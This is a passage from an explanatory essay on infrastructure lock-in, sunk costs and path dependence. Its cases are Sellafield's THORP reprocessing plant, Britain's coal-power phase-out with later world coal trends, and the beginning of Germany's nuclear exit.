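If customers leave a network with high fixed costs, those who remain have to pay for all of it. Insull's network would have faced this problem if its factories had left. The same effect appears in Arthur's example of road and rail, where each becomes cheaper per ton carried as its traffic grows, so the one that loses traffic becomes more expensive and needs regular subsidies to stay efficient.

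Suppose a town has a heating network that costs $600,000 a year to maintain, however many homes it serves. Fuel costs another $200 a year per home. A household that leaves the network can heat its home with its own equipment for $1,000 a year. These figures are also invented.

| Homes on the network | Fixed cost per home | Total cost per home |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $600 | $800 |
| 750 | $800 | $1,000 |
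| 500 | $1,200 | $1,400 |
| 200 | $3,000 | $3,200 |

With all 1,000 homes connected, nobody saves money by leaving. If more than 250 leave anyway, perhaps because they dislike the company, the network becomes more expensive than the alternative and the others have a reason to leave too. The last to leave will be tenants who cannot install their own equipment and people who cannot afford it. A system can therefore keep its users for decades and then lose them quickly, which does not follow from the irreversibility argument.

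A partial exit can also cost more than either staying or leaving completely. The town spends $800,000 a year if everyone stays on the network and $1 million if everyone leaves. If half leave, it spends $1.2 million, because it pays for both the whole network and 500 sets of private equipment. Officials who judge the change by the bills halfway through will overestimate the final cost. The higher cost of a partial exit also gives them a sound reason to set one closing date for everyone, or not to begin at all.

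### Money already spent

The reasons described so far for keeping an existing system are sound. The sunk-cost fallacy, the error of treating unrecoverable spending as a reason to continue, also leads people to keep it.

Suppose the city still owes $200 million on the incinerator and must repay $16 million a year for 20 years, whether or not the incinerator runs. If the debt is counted in both options and the cost of the smoke is included, keeping the incinerator costs $101 million a year and replacing it costs $94 million. A council that commits the sunk-cost fallacy adds the debt only to the cost of closure. It then compares $85 million with $94 million and keeps the more expensive plant.

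Cantarelli, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2010), in *Lock-in and Its Influence on the Project Performance of Large-Scale Transportation Infrastructure*, explain why people make this mistake. Most people dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain. Stopping a project makes the loss certain, while continuing leaves some chance of success. Decision-makers also want to justify their earlier decisions, and stopping looks like a public admission of failure. Psychologists call the result escalating commitment, in which people invest more in a failing course of action because of what they have already invested.

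The researchers look for these signs in the Betuweroute, a freight railway of about 160 kilometres from the port of Rotterdam towards Germany. Dutch politicians included the line in a national transport plan in 1990 before anyone had studied alternatives, such as carrying more freight on inland waterways. An agreement with Germany about the connecting track made it harder to withdraw. The lower house of parliament approved the line in 1994, the government reconsidered it and confirmed it in 1996, and it opened in 2007. The case shows that commitment formed years before construction, when there was little money to lose. It is weaker evidence of what caused the decision, because a government that believed in the railway for good reasons would also have signed agreements and defended its plans.

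Fear of blame also favours the existing system. *Lock-in* (Helmrich, Chester and colleagues, 2023), a study of infrastructure management, discusses omission bias, the tendency to feel worse about a failure that follows an attempted repair than one that follows inaction. A manager who keeps an ageing system until it breaks may feel less responsible than one who replaces it and sees the new system perform badly in its first year.

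### Walker's study of a nuclear plant

In *Entrapment in large technology systems* (2000), William Walker, a British scholar of nuclear policy, argues that nobody can build a large system without contracts, organisations and political promises, because investors would not otherwise take the risk. These commitments can then keep an inferior technology going long after its owners should have abandoned it. His example is THORP, the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant at Sellafield in north-west England, which separated plutonium and uranium from used nuclear fuel.

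*Endless Trouble* (Forwood, MacKerron and Walker, 2019) covers the plant's whole history. Parliament approved the plant in 1978, when planners expected new fast reactors to need large amounts of plutonium. The state-owned company British Nuclear Fuels then signed contracts with electricity companies in Japan, Germany and elsewhere, under which the customers paid the cost of the work plus a margin. These contracts helped pay for construction, which cost £2.8 billion in 1989 prices. By the time the plant was ready, Britain had given up its fast-reactor programme and storing used fuel had become cheaper than reprocessing it.

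Between December 1992 and July 1993, senior civil servants met to decide what to advise ministers. Under one proposal, Britain would scrap the plant before it opened, store the foreign fuel for a fee and supply any plutonium its customers needed from existing stocks. It would also avoid the expense of dismantling a radioactive plant, because this one was not yet contaminated. The civil servants did not take the proposal seriously. They feared that customers would demand their money back and that Japanese firms would hesitate to invest in Britain.

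The costs of stopping the Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant were easier to put in figures than the gains. A business column in The Independent put the customers' advance payments at £1.9 billion and the possible bill for costs and damages at £5 billion. In Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament, a minister passed on the company's estimate that delay was reducing its profits by about £2 million a week, roughly twice the rate implied by its own forecast of £500 million in profit over ten years. The gains from stopping depended on how well a new kind of plant would work and what it would cost to clean up decades later. That June, the House of Commons voted down a motion, recorded in Hansard's *Thermal Oxide Reprocessing Plant*, that called on the government to publish the contracts and its economic calculations before deciding.

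The government's reasoning was partly sound, because although the £2.8 billion was a sunk cost, a court order to repay customers would have been a new expense for British taxpayers. But the government treated the contracts as fixed when they may have been negotiable. Walker writes that the Japanese and German companies also wanted to escape from reprocessing, but that their own countries' laws and storage problems prevented them. Sadnicki, Barker and MacKerron argued for renegotiation in *THORP* (1999), five years after the plant opened, when the contracts were the main reason it was still running.

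THORP began work in 1994 and processed about 400 tonnes of fuel a year on average, although it was designed for 1,200. After a serious leak in 2005, the Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, which had just taken over the site, considered closing the plant permanently. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, the authority concluded that not restarting would cost several hundred million pounds, again because of the contracts. The plant closed in 2018, when the contracts were complete, so closing no longer carried penalties, and continuing would have required billions of pounds of new equipment.

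The authority's latest estimate for decommissioning the plant is £3.7 billion, much of it needed only because the plant opened. The 1993 decision to open it therefore both postponed and greatly increased the cost of dismantling, whereas keeping the city's incinerator only postpones that cost. Walker and his co-authors, long-standing critics of the project, acknowledge that nobody has published a full balance sheet and credit the project with bringing well-paid jobs to a poor region. Even so, the plant's output fell so far short of its design that the optimistic case for opening it is hard to defend.

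### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology and decision-making, explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why societies often discover a problem when it is already expensive to fix. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. However, "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

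Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee the air pollution they would cause. Later governments understood the pollution but had to deal with millions of cars and everything that people had built around them. Groups that benefit from a technology also grow along with it. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that by the time people know which controls they want, these groups can obstruct those controls.

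Collingridge thought prediction was hopeless, so he advised people to make decisions whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct quickly and at little expense. Genus and Stirling connect this with size, since a system of many small units leaves more choices open than one that relies on a few very large units and specialised, expensive infrastructure. This advice conflicts with the way electricity companies grew, since Insull made power cheap by concentrating production in large stations. The features that produce the savings that persuade people to join a system can also make it hard to correct.

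Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that Collingridge gives no way to decide how much to spend on it. If nobody in 1908 could foresee air pollution, nobody could have worked out how much it was worth spending to keep the car industry easy to redirect. Croy also doubts that people are usually so ignorant. After decades of experience with cars, planners in 1990 could foresee the effects of an electric car much better than anyone in 1908 could foresee those of the petrol car. He recommends keeping at least some easily corrected options among those under development, which is a more modest and usable rule. It would have applied to THORP, because dry storage of used fuel was a known alternative that Britain could have developed alongside reprocessing.

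### How much lock-in is a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that history constrains present choices but deny that this usually means something has gone wrong. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, which the incinerator can illustrate.

- **First degree.** An early decision has lasting effects, but it was a good decision. The city built the incinerator knowing that it would keep it for decades, and the incinerator served it well.
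- **Second degree.** The decision turns out badly, but nobody could have known. Doctors discover only after 20 years that the smoke is harmful. The city regrets its choice, but it did not choose foolishly.
- **Third degree.** A better option is available and people know enough to choose it, but they do not. The city knows that the smoke makes replacement cheaper overall and keeps the incinerator anyway.

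They call only the third degree "remediable", meaning that a workable arrangement for reaching the better outcome exists or once existed. They argue that writers often find evidence for the first two degrees and then draw conclusions that need the third. For example, a country's continued use of a power grid it planned a century ago establishes only the first degree.

They also think the third degree is rare, because people can profit from correcting a known mistake. In Arthur's example, everyone gains 14 if all hundred users move from A to B. A company that owned B could give its early users a discount and recover the money later, once B was worth more to everyone. For A to persist, somebody must know that B is better but fail to profit from it.

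Liebowitz and Margolis's main historical case is the competition between the Betamax and VHS home video formats, which economists had used as an example of a worse product winning by luck. They point out that Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. VHS overtook it within months of its American launch in 1977, because its larger cassette recorded for longer. An early lead did not lock customers in when a rival offered something they wanted more. The case is good evidence about consumer goods but weaker evidence about infrastructure. Most customers were buying their first video recorder, whereas a city that removes a motorway or a water system has to change something people already use every day.

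Arthur's model suggests a reply based on coordination failure, in which everyone would gain by moving together but nobody gains by moving first. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that this could produce a third-degree case, but add that arranging the move also has a cost. If consulting every user would cost more than the move would bring, staying is efficient. They are right to warn against comparing real systems with imaginary ones. But their position is difficult to refute, because any lasting lock-in can be explained by saying that ending it must have cost too much. The claim is informative only with a separate estimate of what coordination would cost. For instance, a government that already regulates a network may be able to announce a closing date for it quite cheaply.

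A second reply is that the chance of profit can remedy uncounted harm only if someone can collect the gain. The people downwind of the incinerator would save $25 million a year if it closed, but no company can charge them for cleaner air. *Understanding carbon lock-in* (Unruh, 2000) applies this kind of reasoning to fossil fuels, arguing that technologies and institutions grew up together in ways that create lasting failures of both markets and policy. The policy failures matter because the usual answer to uncounted harm is government action. Liebowitz and Margolis caution that a problem private action cannot solve may have no other solution either. THORP gives them some support, since a state-owned company ran it and successive governments protected it.

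*Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories* (Dolfsma and Leydesdorff, 2009) models mathematically how a lock-in might end. In the model, a technology and its market can hold each other in place, and even very large changes in their strength usually fail to restore competition. Disturbing the pair takes a third influence, such as political decision-making, though that influence can also strengthen the lock-in. Because the paper uses equations rather than historical cases, it shows that a political route out is possible but gives little evidence of how often governments take it.

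### What a fair calculation includes

A fair comparison has to include the harm each option does to outsiders. Keeping the incinerator means smoke, while replacing it means lorry traffic to the new plant and losses for workers who cannot find similar jobs. The new plant will probably also cost more than its builders say. Cantarelli and colleagues cite research that found cost overruns in 86 percent of large transport projects, with an average overrun of 28 percent. With an overrun of that size, replacing the incinerator would cost $89 million a year and keeping it would cost $85 million, including the smoke, so keeping it would again be cheaper.

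The calculation also has to show who pays. In the basic example, the city saves $18 million a year by keeping the incinerator and its neighbours lose $25 million. Both sides could be better off if the neighbours paid the city $20 million a year to replace it, but they are numerous and scattered, and many would resent paying to stop someone else's smoke. If the city pays, its taxpayers will resist even though the region as a whole gains. Some costs are only transfers. If Britain had repaid THORP's customers, its taxpayers would have lost money that the Japanese and German companies gained. Cleaning a contaminated plant, by contrast, uses up labour and materials. A government may reasonably care more about its own taxpayers, but it should not count a transfer as a cost to everyone.

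The time horizon can decide which plant is cheaper. If both plants lasted 40 years instead of 20, the new one would cost $65 million a year at 5 percent interest, and the gap would narrow from $18 million to $5 million. At 2 percent it would cost $52 million, and replacement would be cheaper even without counting the damage from smoke. High interest rates also make distant clean-up costs look very small. At 5 percent, a bill of £1 billion due in a hundred years counts as less than £8 million today. The official plan for cleaning up the whole Sellafield site runs to 2120, so the interest rate largely determines how much its later stages appear to matter.

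Finally, the option to change course later has a value, which may favour either side. Suppose the harm from the smoke is equally likely to be $5 million or $45 million a year, and doctors will know which in five years. The average is $25 million, so replacing the incinerator now saves an average of $7 million a year. Waiting gives up that saving for five years, but lets the city replace the incinerator only if the harm turns out to be $45 million. Over 20 years, waiting is the better choice, as long as replacement does not become more expensive in the meantime.

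At THORP the same reasoning favoured stopping. In 1993 Britain could have left the plant clean and opened it later if demand for plutonium recovered, but once it had processed radioactive fuel, nobody could make it clean again at a reasonable price. An option also has value only if someone uses it. In the 1978 debate the energy secretary, Tony Benn, assured doubters in the Commons that they could review the plant at many stages. Walker writes that Parliament then ignored the plant for 15 years, until the company asked for permission to switch it on.

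## Coal power: Britain's exit and how often others matched it

Contracts kept THORP open until they ran out, but coal-fired electricity had far more holding it in place. Unruh calls the persistence of economies built on fossil fuels carbon lock-in. In his account of electricity, regulators approve new power stations, and the larger system supplies cheaper and more reliable power. Customers then use more of it and inventors find new uses for it, so demand rises and regulators approve more stations. He calls the equipment and institutions that grow up around such a loop a techno-institutional complex.

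Everyone in the complex has a reason to protect it. American companies financed almost 90 percent of their investment between 1952 and 1995 from their own earnings, and they tended to put the money into what they already did well. Banks prefer borrowers with collateral and a record of repayment, which usually means established firms. A regulator who fears losing their job after a blackout will choose proven equipment, and students train for jobs that already exist. Fossil fuel companies are few enough to organise against a climate law, whereas the people the law would help are spread across the world.

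On this account, a country with a large coal fleet will change slowly, and its government may well make matters worse. Unruh wrote that lock-in can "only delay" replacement but set no limit on the delay, so his theory fits both a quick exit and a slow one. Britain's exit is therefore more useful for testing whether firms, regulators and rules protected one another, as the theory claims, than for testing its prediction about speed.

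### How Britain came to depend on coal

The world's first coal-fired power station opened on London's Holborn Viaduct in 1882. By the time Britain's last one closed, the country's stations had burned 4.6 billion tonnes of coal, according to *How the UK became the first G7 country to phase out coal* (Lempriere, Evans and colleagues, 2024).

Most of the stations that mattered in coal power's final years dated from the decades after the Second World War, when electricity demand more than quadrupled in 20 years. Large new coal stations met more than half of the increase, according to *Closing the coal chapter* (2024), a history by the industry's trade association, Energy UK. The state owned the industry and put most of these stations near the coalfields of the Trent Valley and South Yorkshire, then built a high-voltage grid to carry their power to London, the Midlands and the North. This is close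 to Unruh's loop, with the state in charge of most of it.

Coal power first declined in the 1990s. The government privatised the electricity industry and relaxed its rules on burning gas for power, North Sea gas production was rising, and companies built about 20 gigawatts of gas stations. Gas overtook coal in 1999. But many coal stations stayed open, and coal's share levelled off. In 2012 coal again supplied more of Britain's electricity than gas, 39 percent compared with 28 percent.

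The second decline was much faster. *The UK's journey to a coal power phase-out* (Mayo, 2024), a report for the energy think tank Ember, traces it from 2012, when coal generated 143 terawatt-hours of electricity (a terawatt-hour, or TWh, is a billion kilowatt-hours). Coal's share of electricity generation fell to about 7 percent in 2017 and 2 percent in 2019. The last station, Ratcliffe-on-Soar in Nottinghamshire, shut on 30 September 2024.

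### Why the second decline went all the way

**Pollution rules and old plants.** European Union laws limited the soot and acid gases that large power stations could emit, and tighter limits took effect in 2016. Ratcliffe dated from 1968, and much of the fleet was about as old. Owners would have had to buy expensive equipment for stations near the end of their lives, and Mayo writes that the older ones were no longer profitable to run. The law had created a renewal point, like the worn-out furnace in the incinerator example. A separate British rule of 2013 limited new fossil fuel stations to 450 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, roughly half of what a coal station emits. A new coal station therefore needed costly equipment to capture the gas, and none was built to replace the old fleet.

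From 2005, power companies had to buy a European allowance for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted, but allowances were cheap. In 2013 Britain added its own charge, Carbon Price Support, which is now £18 a tonne. A coal power station emits about twice as much carbon dioxide per unit of electricity as a gas one, so it pays about twice as much of this charge per unit.

The effect depends on the order in which stations run. Those with the lowest running costs run first, and the others run only when demand is high enough to need them. Suppose that for each megawatt-hour of electricity, coal costs £25 and emits 0.9 tonnes of carbon dioxide, gas costs £35 and emits 0.45 tonnes, and a European allowance costs £5. Every figure in this example except the £18 charge is hypothetical.

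| Carbon price per tonne | Running cost of coal | Running cost of gas | Which runs first |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £25.00 | £35.00 | Coal |
| £5 (European allowance only) | £29.50 | £37.25 | Coal |
| £23 (allowance plus British charge) | £45.70 | £45.35 | Gas |
| £23, after the price of gas doubles | £45.70 | £80.35 | Coal |

Gas becomes cheaper to run than coal when the carbon price exceeds the difference in their fuel costs divided by the difference in their emissions. Here that is £10 divided by 0.45 tonnes, or about £22 a tonne. A charge has little effect on which stations run until it passes that level, when it can shift a large part of the country's output from coal to gas within months. This is roughly what happened in Britain. As the charge rose, coal became more expensive to run than gas for the first time since 2010, and gas generation jumped from 100 TWh in 2015 to 143 TWh in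 2016.

Because nobody builds that much capacity in a year, most of the extra power must have come from existing gas stations that had been running below their limits. The replacement rule normally favours the old system because only the replacement's cost still includes construction. In Britain the gas stations had already been built in the 1990s, so a modest tax was enough to shift generation from coal to gas.

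**Contracts for wind and solar.** From 2014 the government auctioned contracts that guaranteed wind and solar developers a price for their electricity, which helped them borrow. Wind and solar output rose from 21 TWh in 2012 to 96 TWh in 2023, and wind supplied 62 of the extra 75 TWh. By the time coal ended, the contracts often credited with this growth had delivered almost 8 gigawatts of projects, while Energy UK puts total wind and solar capacity in 2023 at about 46 gigawatts. Earlier subsidy schemes must account for much of the rest. A 2010 change that let new stations connect to the grid within a few years also helped. Mayo also lists the 2019 agreement between the government and the offshore wind industry among the causes, but coal's share of electricity had already fallen to 2 percent by then.

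In 2015 the government announced that coal power would end by 2025, a date it later brought forward to 2024. Coal had almost gone by 2019, so the deadline cannot have driven out much coal by itself. It probably mattered more to investment, because an owner will not buy an upgrade that takes 15 years to pay for itself for a station with ten years left. Lempriere and colleagues also stress that ten years' notice gave companies time to plan.

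**Falling demand.** British electricity demand fell by 16 percent after 2012. Higher prices and more efficient appliances contributed, and Energy UK also lists the ban on incandescent bulbs as a reason.

Neither Mayo nor Energy UK estimates how much each cause contributed, but Mayo's figures allow a rough account of the changes in electricity supply and demand. Coal output fell by about 140 TWh between 2012 and 2023. The increase in wind and solar output equals a little over half of that fall, and the drop in demand, about 60 TWh, equals a little over two-fifths. Gas output was about the same in 2023 as in 2012. Imports and other sources account for the small remainder.

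The arithmetic does not establish what caused the exit, because wind farms and lower demand reduce the need for whichever power station is most expensive to run. Before the carbon charge, that was usually a gas station. Without the charge, the same wind farms and the same fall in demand might have closed gas stations and left much of the coal in place. Mayo's statement that coal declined "without switching to gas" holds when 2012 is compared with 2023, but in the years between, gas replaced coal and wind then replaced gas.

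### Who paid for the exit

Neither report gives the losses of the coal stations' owners. Those losses were probably modest compared with what the owners of young stations would face, since a station built in the 1960s has had decades to earn back its cost. Some owners kept their sites in use by switching fuel. Drax, in Yorkshire, converted 2.6 gigawatts to biomass, mostly wood pellets, and Lynemouth converted 0.4 gigawatts.

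Electricity customers paid part of the cost through the carbon charge, which raised the running costs of gas as well as coal. They also paid to keep coal available. The Capacity Market paid stations to be ready to run on cold evenings, even if they produced nothing. In the winter of 2022–23, after Russia's invasion of Ukraine had disrupted gas supplies, the grid operator spent between £220 million and £420 million to keep four coal units on standby. Mayo weighs these costs against £2.9 billion of coal, at 2023 prices, that the extra wind and solar power made unnecessary. That figure is not a net saving because it leaves out the cost of building the turbines and panels.

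Miners suffered the heaviest losses, and much earlier. The coal industry employed about 700,000 people in the late 1950s, just over 200,000 in 1980 and fewer than 10,000 by the mid-1990s. Many miners never worked again, and former mining areas remain poor. Energy UK calls this "perhaps the archetype of an unjust transition".

These earlier losses may also help explain why the final exit met so little resistance. Britain had begun importing much of the coal it burned, and the cost of imports peaked in 2008 at almost £6 billion in today's money. In Unruh's terms, the complex had lost its largest group of defenders before the government taxed coal out of the market. Other governments may have to close stations and mines at the same time.

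### What remained, and whether coal could return

Britain replaced coal but kept the grid. Customers noticed little, and companies had often built gas stations beside the old coal stations to use the same connections. New lines for wind power will use some of those connections too. One estimate puts the cost of the next round of grid expansion at £58 billion, and planners expect demand to rise again as people buy electric cars and heat pumps. Lopez's objection to the central grid and Illich's complaint about output without limits therefore apply to Britain as much as before. Coal has almost disappeared from the rest of the British economy too, with total use in 2023 less than a tenth of the 2010 level, but gas still heats about 80 percent of homes.

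Closing the coal stations made Britain's exit much harder to reverse than the carbon charge alone would have. The last row of the table above suggests how a reversal could have happened. When gas prices soared in 2022, coal would have become the cheaper fuel again in many hours, and the standby units did generate some power. But most stations had already closed, and coal's long decline continued. The operator tried and failed to keep the remaining units for another winter. A future government could repeal the carbon charge in one budget and the emissions limit in one act, but it would then need a company willing to build a new coal station.

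### How often large countries have given up a fuel

Britain's exit from coal power could be an exception. The best evidence on this comes from Vinichenko, Cherp and Jewell (2021), who looked for declines in the use of coal, oil or gas for electricity between 1960 and 2018 in *Historical precedents and feasibility of rapid coal and gas decline*. They covered 105 countries that generate more than 10 TWh a year, five world regions and the world as a whole. For each ten-year period, they divided the fall in a fuel's output by the country's average electricity supply. If a country with a steady supply of 200 TWh a year cuts coal power from 80 TWh to 50 TWh over ten years, the decline is 15 percent.

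The researchers found 245 ten-year declines. Counting recent government pledges to end coal power as well, 147 were larger than 5 percent. To find precedents for the cuts that climate targets require, they concentrated on electricity systems of more than 100 TWh, about the size of Norway's or the Netherlands'. That left 43 cases, of which 37 were national, five regional and one global.

| Size of system | Fastest declines over ten years |
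|---|---|
| Countries under 50 TWh a year | 10 of the 11 declines above 30 percent, including Denmark's in 2007–2017 |
| Countries of 100 to 1,000 TWh | Almost all below 25 percent; British coal in 2007–2017 reached 30 percent |
| Countries over 1,000 TWh | Rarely above 10 percent; American coal in 2008–2018 reached 19 percent |
| OECD, the club of mostly rich countries | 11 percent, for coal in 2008–2018 |
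| World | 5 percent, for oil in 1977–1987 |

Vinichenko and colleagues attribute the faster declines in small countries to the greater variety of large systems. A large system has many kinds of power station, region and political interest, so a price change or a new law seldom affects all of them at once. The researchers checked whether the pattern arose merely because there are more small countries, and concluded that it did not.

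Growing demand for electricity also makes replacement harder, because new stations must cover the growth before they can replace old ones. France did both with nuclear power after the oil crises of the 1970s, while demand was rising quickly. In most such cases, governments feared losing their fuel imports or had found a new fuel at home. Many swapped one fossil fuel for another, which let them keep much of the same equipment. Falling demand was the main cause of decline only when the Soviet Union dissolved and its heavy industry collapsed. That unplanned decline cut the region's electricity supply by more than a quarter between 1988 and 1998.

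Among the larger systems, Britain's decline between 2007 and 2017 is the only one of more than 20 percent that relied on wind power and lower demand. The others came from nuclear power, economic collapse or a switch to another fossil fuel. Britain's decline continued after the study's data end, and by the same method, Mayo's figures imply a fall of roughly 40 percent between 2012 and 2023.

The study comes closer to giving a base rate than the hand-picked cases of Stegmaier and colleagues or Sovacool and colleagues, but it does not quite give one. It reports how fast fuels declined, but not how often countries gave up a fuel in the decades when they could have. The 147 cases also include promises that governments had not yet kept. Many ten-year declines came before or after a period of growth, so some of the fuels returned.

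Britain's example may be harder to follow where coal stations are younger. Coal stations in the OECD were on average 31 years old when their decline began in 2008, while those in Asia averaged 12 years in 2020. Asian owners are decades from the renewal point that British owners had reached, so a tax that closed their stations would leave much larger stranded assets.

### Whether new sources replace old ones

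A fuel can decline in one country even if new energy sources do not generally replace old ones. In *Do alternative energy sources displace fossil fuels?* (2012), the American sociologist Richard York tested whether they do, using data from most of the world's nations over about fifty years. He found that when a country added 100 TWh of hydroelectric, nuclear or wind power, its fossil-fuel generation was on average less than 10 TWh lower than it would otherwise have been. For energy of all kinds, each new unit from non-fossil sources displaced less than a quarter of a unit of fossil fuel. York concluded that building alternatives would not be enough to suppress fossil fuels.

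Britain did far better than York's average. Between 2012 and 2023, wind and solar generation grew by 75 TWh and replaced fossil fuel generation about one for one, since fossil generation fell by about 80 TWh after excluding the roughly 60 TWh that lower demand made unnecessary. Different conditions help explain the gap. Most of York's fifty years were years of rapid growth, when countries built dams and reactors because they needed more electricity from every source, and few governments charged for carbon or banned new coal stations. New clean power can also replace other clean power, as it partly did in Germany, where coal stations kept running while reactors closed.

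A later study of 146 nations, *Where are Fossil Fuels Displaced by Alternatives?*, extends the data to 2021 and still finds that alternatives only partly displaced fossil fuels. It also finds that middle-ranking economies displaced fossil fuels at a higher average rate than the richest ones, so wealth alone does not explain Britain's exit from coal.

The French historian Jean-Baptiste Fressoz goes further in his book *More and More and More*. In *There has never been a true 'transition' away from coal, oil*, he writes that energy history is a story "not of substitution, but of accumulation". Part of his evidence is that industries that seem to replace one another often supply one another. The Pensive Quill's review of the book (2025) mentions the timber that propped up coal mine tunnels, and wood for railways and crates. The Nation (2025) summarises his argument as saying that producing each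 fuel intensifies the use of the others. Wood still supplied twice as much energy as nuclear power in 2024, according to Fressoz, and the coal station at Drax now burns it.

In the CNRS News interview *The myth of energy transition* (2025), he says that climate policy should rely on available and affordable technologies, and he does not argue against wind and solar power. He objects to the comforting idea that societies will change their energy supply again because they have done so before.

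Vinichenko and colleagues agree with him about world totals, noting that no primary energy source has declined globally since the industrial revolution began, but they draw a different conclusion. World use of a fuel can rise while dozens of countries give it up, and those countries are the ones to study to learn how that happens.

### World coal use in 2025 and 2026

Fressoz is still right about total coal use. The world used a record 8.84 billion tonnes in 2025, and the International Energy Agency's *Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026) forecasts 8.94 billion for 2026. At Mayo's conversion rate, Britain burned about 53 million tonnes of coal for electricity in 2012, or 0.6 percent of what the world uses now. The increase forecast for 2026 is almost twice Britain's 2012 amount.

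The agency expects India and China each to burn roughly 50 million tonnes more in 2026 than in 2025. Ritchie and Rosado (2026), in *Global CO2 emissions from fossil fuels are set to fall in 2026*, report a slight rise in coal use in 2026. Their colleague Max Roser at Our World in Data notes that coal use outside China has barely changed since the late 1980s. Almost all the growth since then has come from China, which now burns more coal than the rest of the world combined. Nearly forty years without growth outside China does not fit the idea of endless accumulation very well, though it is not a decline either. In Poland, long among the most coal-dependent countries in Europe, coal's share of electricity fell from 71 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. Vinichenko and colleagues found few larger systems that lost as much in ten years, although they did not measure exactly the fall in share.

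York's estimate now looks most out of date for electricity. In 2025 coal power fell in both China and India, the first time in half a century that it had fallen in both countries in the same year. India's decline may mean little, because a long monsoon filled its reservoirs and reduced the need for cooling. China's is stronger evidence, because demand there grew strongly and new renewable power more than covered the growth. Deng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Global carbon emissions and decarbonization in 2025*, estimate that worldwide emissions from the power sector fell by 0.9 percent. They also estimate that clean electricity avoided 10.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, but that figure depends on an assumption about what people would have burned instead, which is what York disputes.

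However, China's total coal use stayed at 4.96 billion tonnes, partly because factories that turn coal into chemicals used more of it. This fits the pattern Fressoz describes, in which a fuel that loses one use gains another. The pattern need not be a general law, since government concern about imported oil helped drive the factories' expansion, and their growth may slow if that concern fades.

The setbacks of 2026 are a further reason for caution. The IEA had predicted in *Global coal demand has reached a plateau* that coal-fired generation would decline from 2026 onward. Then war in the Middle East cut shipments of liquefied gas through the Strait of Hormuz. According to the IEA's *Global coal demand set to increase this year amid Middle East conflict* (2026), higher gas prices sent power companies back to coal, and El Niño added to demand in Asia by reducing hydroelectric output and increasing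 the need for cooling. If gas shipments recover, the agency expects coal use to fall by 0.4 percent in 2027 but remain above its 2025 level.

Even so, the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) projects that total fossil emissions will fall by 0.4 percent this year while coal emissions rise by 0.6 percent. Solar power, wind power and electric vehicles are meeting two thirds of the growth in energy demand, a much larger displacement than York found.

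The countries that went back to coal still had stations to run. South Korea generated 30 percent more electricity from coal in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. Japan's government lifted restrictions on payments to coal stations for staying available. In the United States, federal emergency orders and postponed closures have kept old stations open, and coal use rose by more than 9.5 percent in 2025 before starting to fall again. Britain faced the same rise in gas prices but had no coal stations left to restart.

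## Nuclear power: Germany's exit and the American restarts

Britain's coal stations were old when the country gave them up, and many needed expensive new equipment to keep running. Germany's last reactors, by contrast, were cheap to run, their owners had long since recovered most of their construction cost, and several could have worked for years more. Under the replacement rule, the owners should have kept them. Germany nevertheless closed all 17 of its working reactors between 2011 and 2023, and by 2026 some of the reactors' former managers were asking the government to bring them back.

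### How Germany reached its decision

Germany built most of its reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, helped by state-funded research and, after the 1973 oil crisis, by a wish to depend less on imported oil. In early 2011 they supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity. The anti-nuclear movement began in the 1970s and helped found the Green party (Deschenes 2022, *Out of phase*). The 1986 Chernobyl accident frightened many more people. The last new reactors started up in 1988 and 1989, about a decade before any government told the industry to close.

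In 1998 the Greens entered the federal government as the junior partner of the Social Democrats. The coalition and the electricity companies agreed on a nuclear exit in June 2000 and signed the agreement a year later, and parliament made it law in 2002. The law banned new nuclear power stations and gave each existing reactor an allowance of electricity it could still produce. The allowances totalled 2,623 TWh, equivalent to a working life of about 32 years per reactor. Companies could transfer part of an old reactor's allowance to a newer one, so closing dates were not fixed in advance. The companies accepted the deal partly because it gave them time to recover their investments.

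In late 2010 Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Free Democrats extended the reactors' lives by 12 years on average. The extension had been in force for about three months when a tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan in March 2011. Merkel suspended the extension within days. In August a new law closed eight reactors permanently and gave the other nine staggered closing dates up to the end of 2022.

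German reactors were no more dangerous in April 2011 than in February, so the decision fits Stegmaier and colleagues' point that governments end a technology only after they come to see it differently. The change also depended on decades of organised opposition, which meant an alternative policy and an accompanying law were already available.

Germany kept to its closing dates with one exception. Six more reactors had shut by the end of 2021. After Russia's invasion of Ukraine cut gas supplies, the government let the last three, Emsland, Isar 2 and Neckarwestheim 2, run for an extra three and a half months, until April 2023. Deschenes cites a 2015 survey in which 81 percent of Germans supported the exit, but when the last reactors closed, a poll for the broadcaster ARD found 59 percent against it.

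### What the state and the owners paid

The government made the exit more expensive for itself by extending the reactors' lives and then withdrawing the extension. The companies sued, and in 2016 the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the exit but ruled that they deserved compensation. The ruling covered money they had invested in reactors during the few months when they could rely on the extension, and electricity that the 2002 law had allowed some companies to generate but that they could no longer produce before the new closing dates. In 2021 the government agreed to pay €2.4 billion, most of it to the Swedish company Vattenfall, which then dropped a larger claim before an international tribunal.

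Under a separate settlement in 2017, the companies paid about €24 billion into a public fund, and in return the state took over the storage and final disposal of radioactive waste. The payment included a surcharge for the risk that disposal would cost more than expected, but taxpayers must cover any further overrun. The companies still have to dismantle the reactors at their own expense.

These sums would have looked like large obstacles in 2010, but they are a poor measure of what the exit cost Germany. The €2.4 billion was a transfer from taxpayers to shareholders, and the country would have had to pay for most of the waste and dismantling whenever the reactors closed. The main cost to the country came from the electricity that replaced the reactors' output.

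### What replaced the reactors

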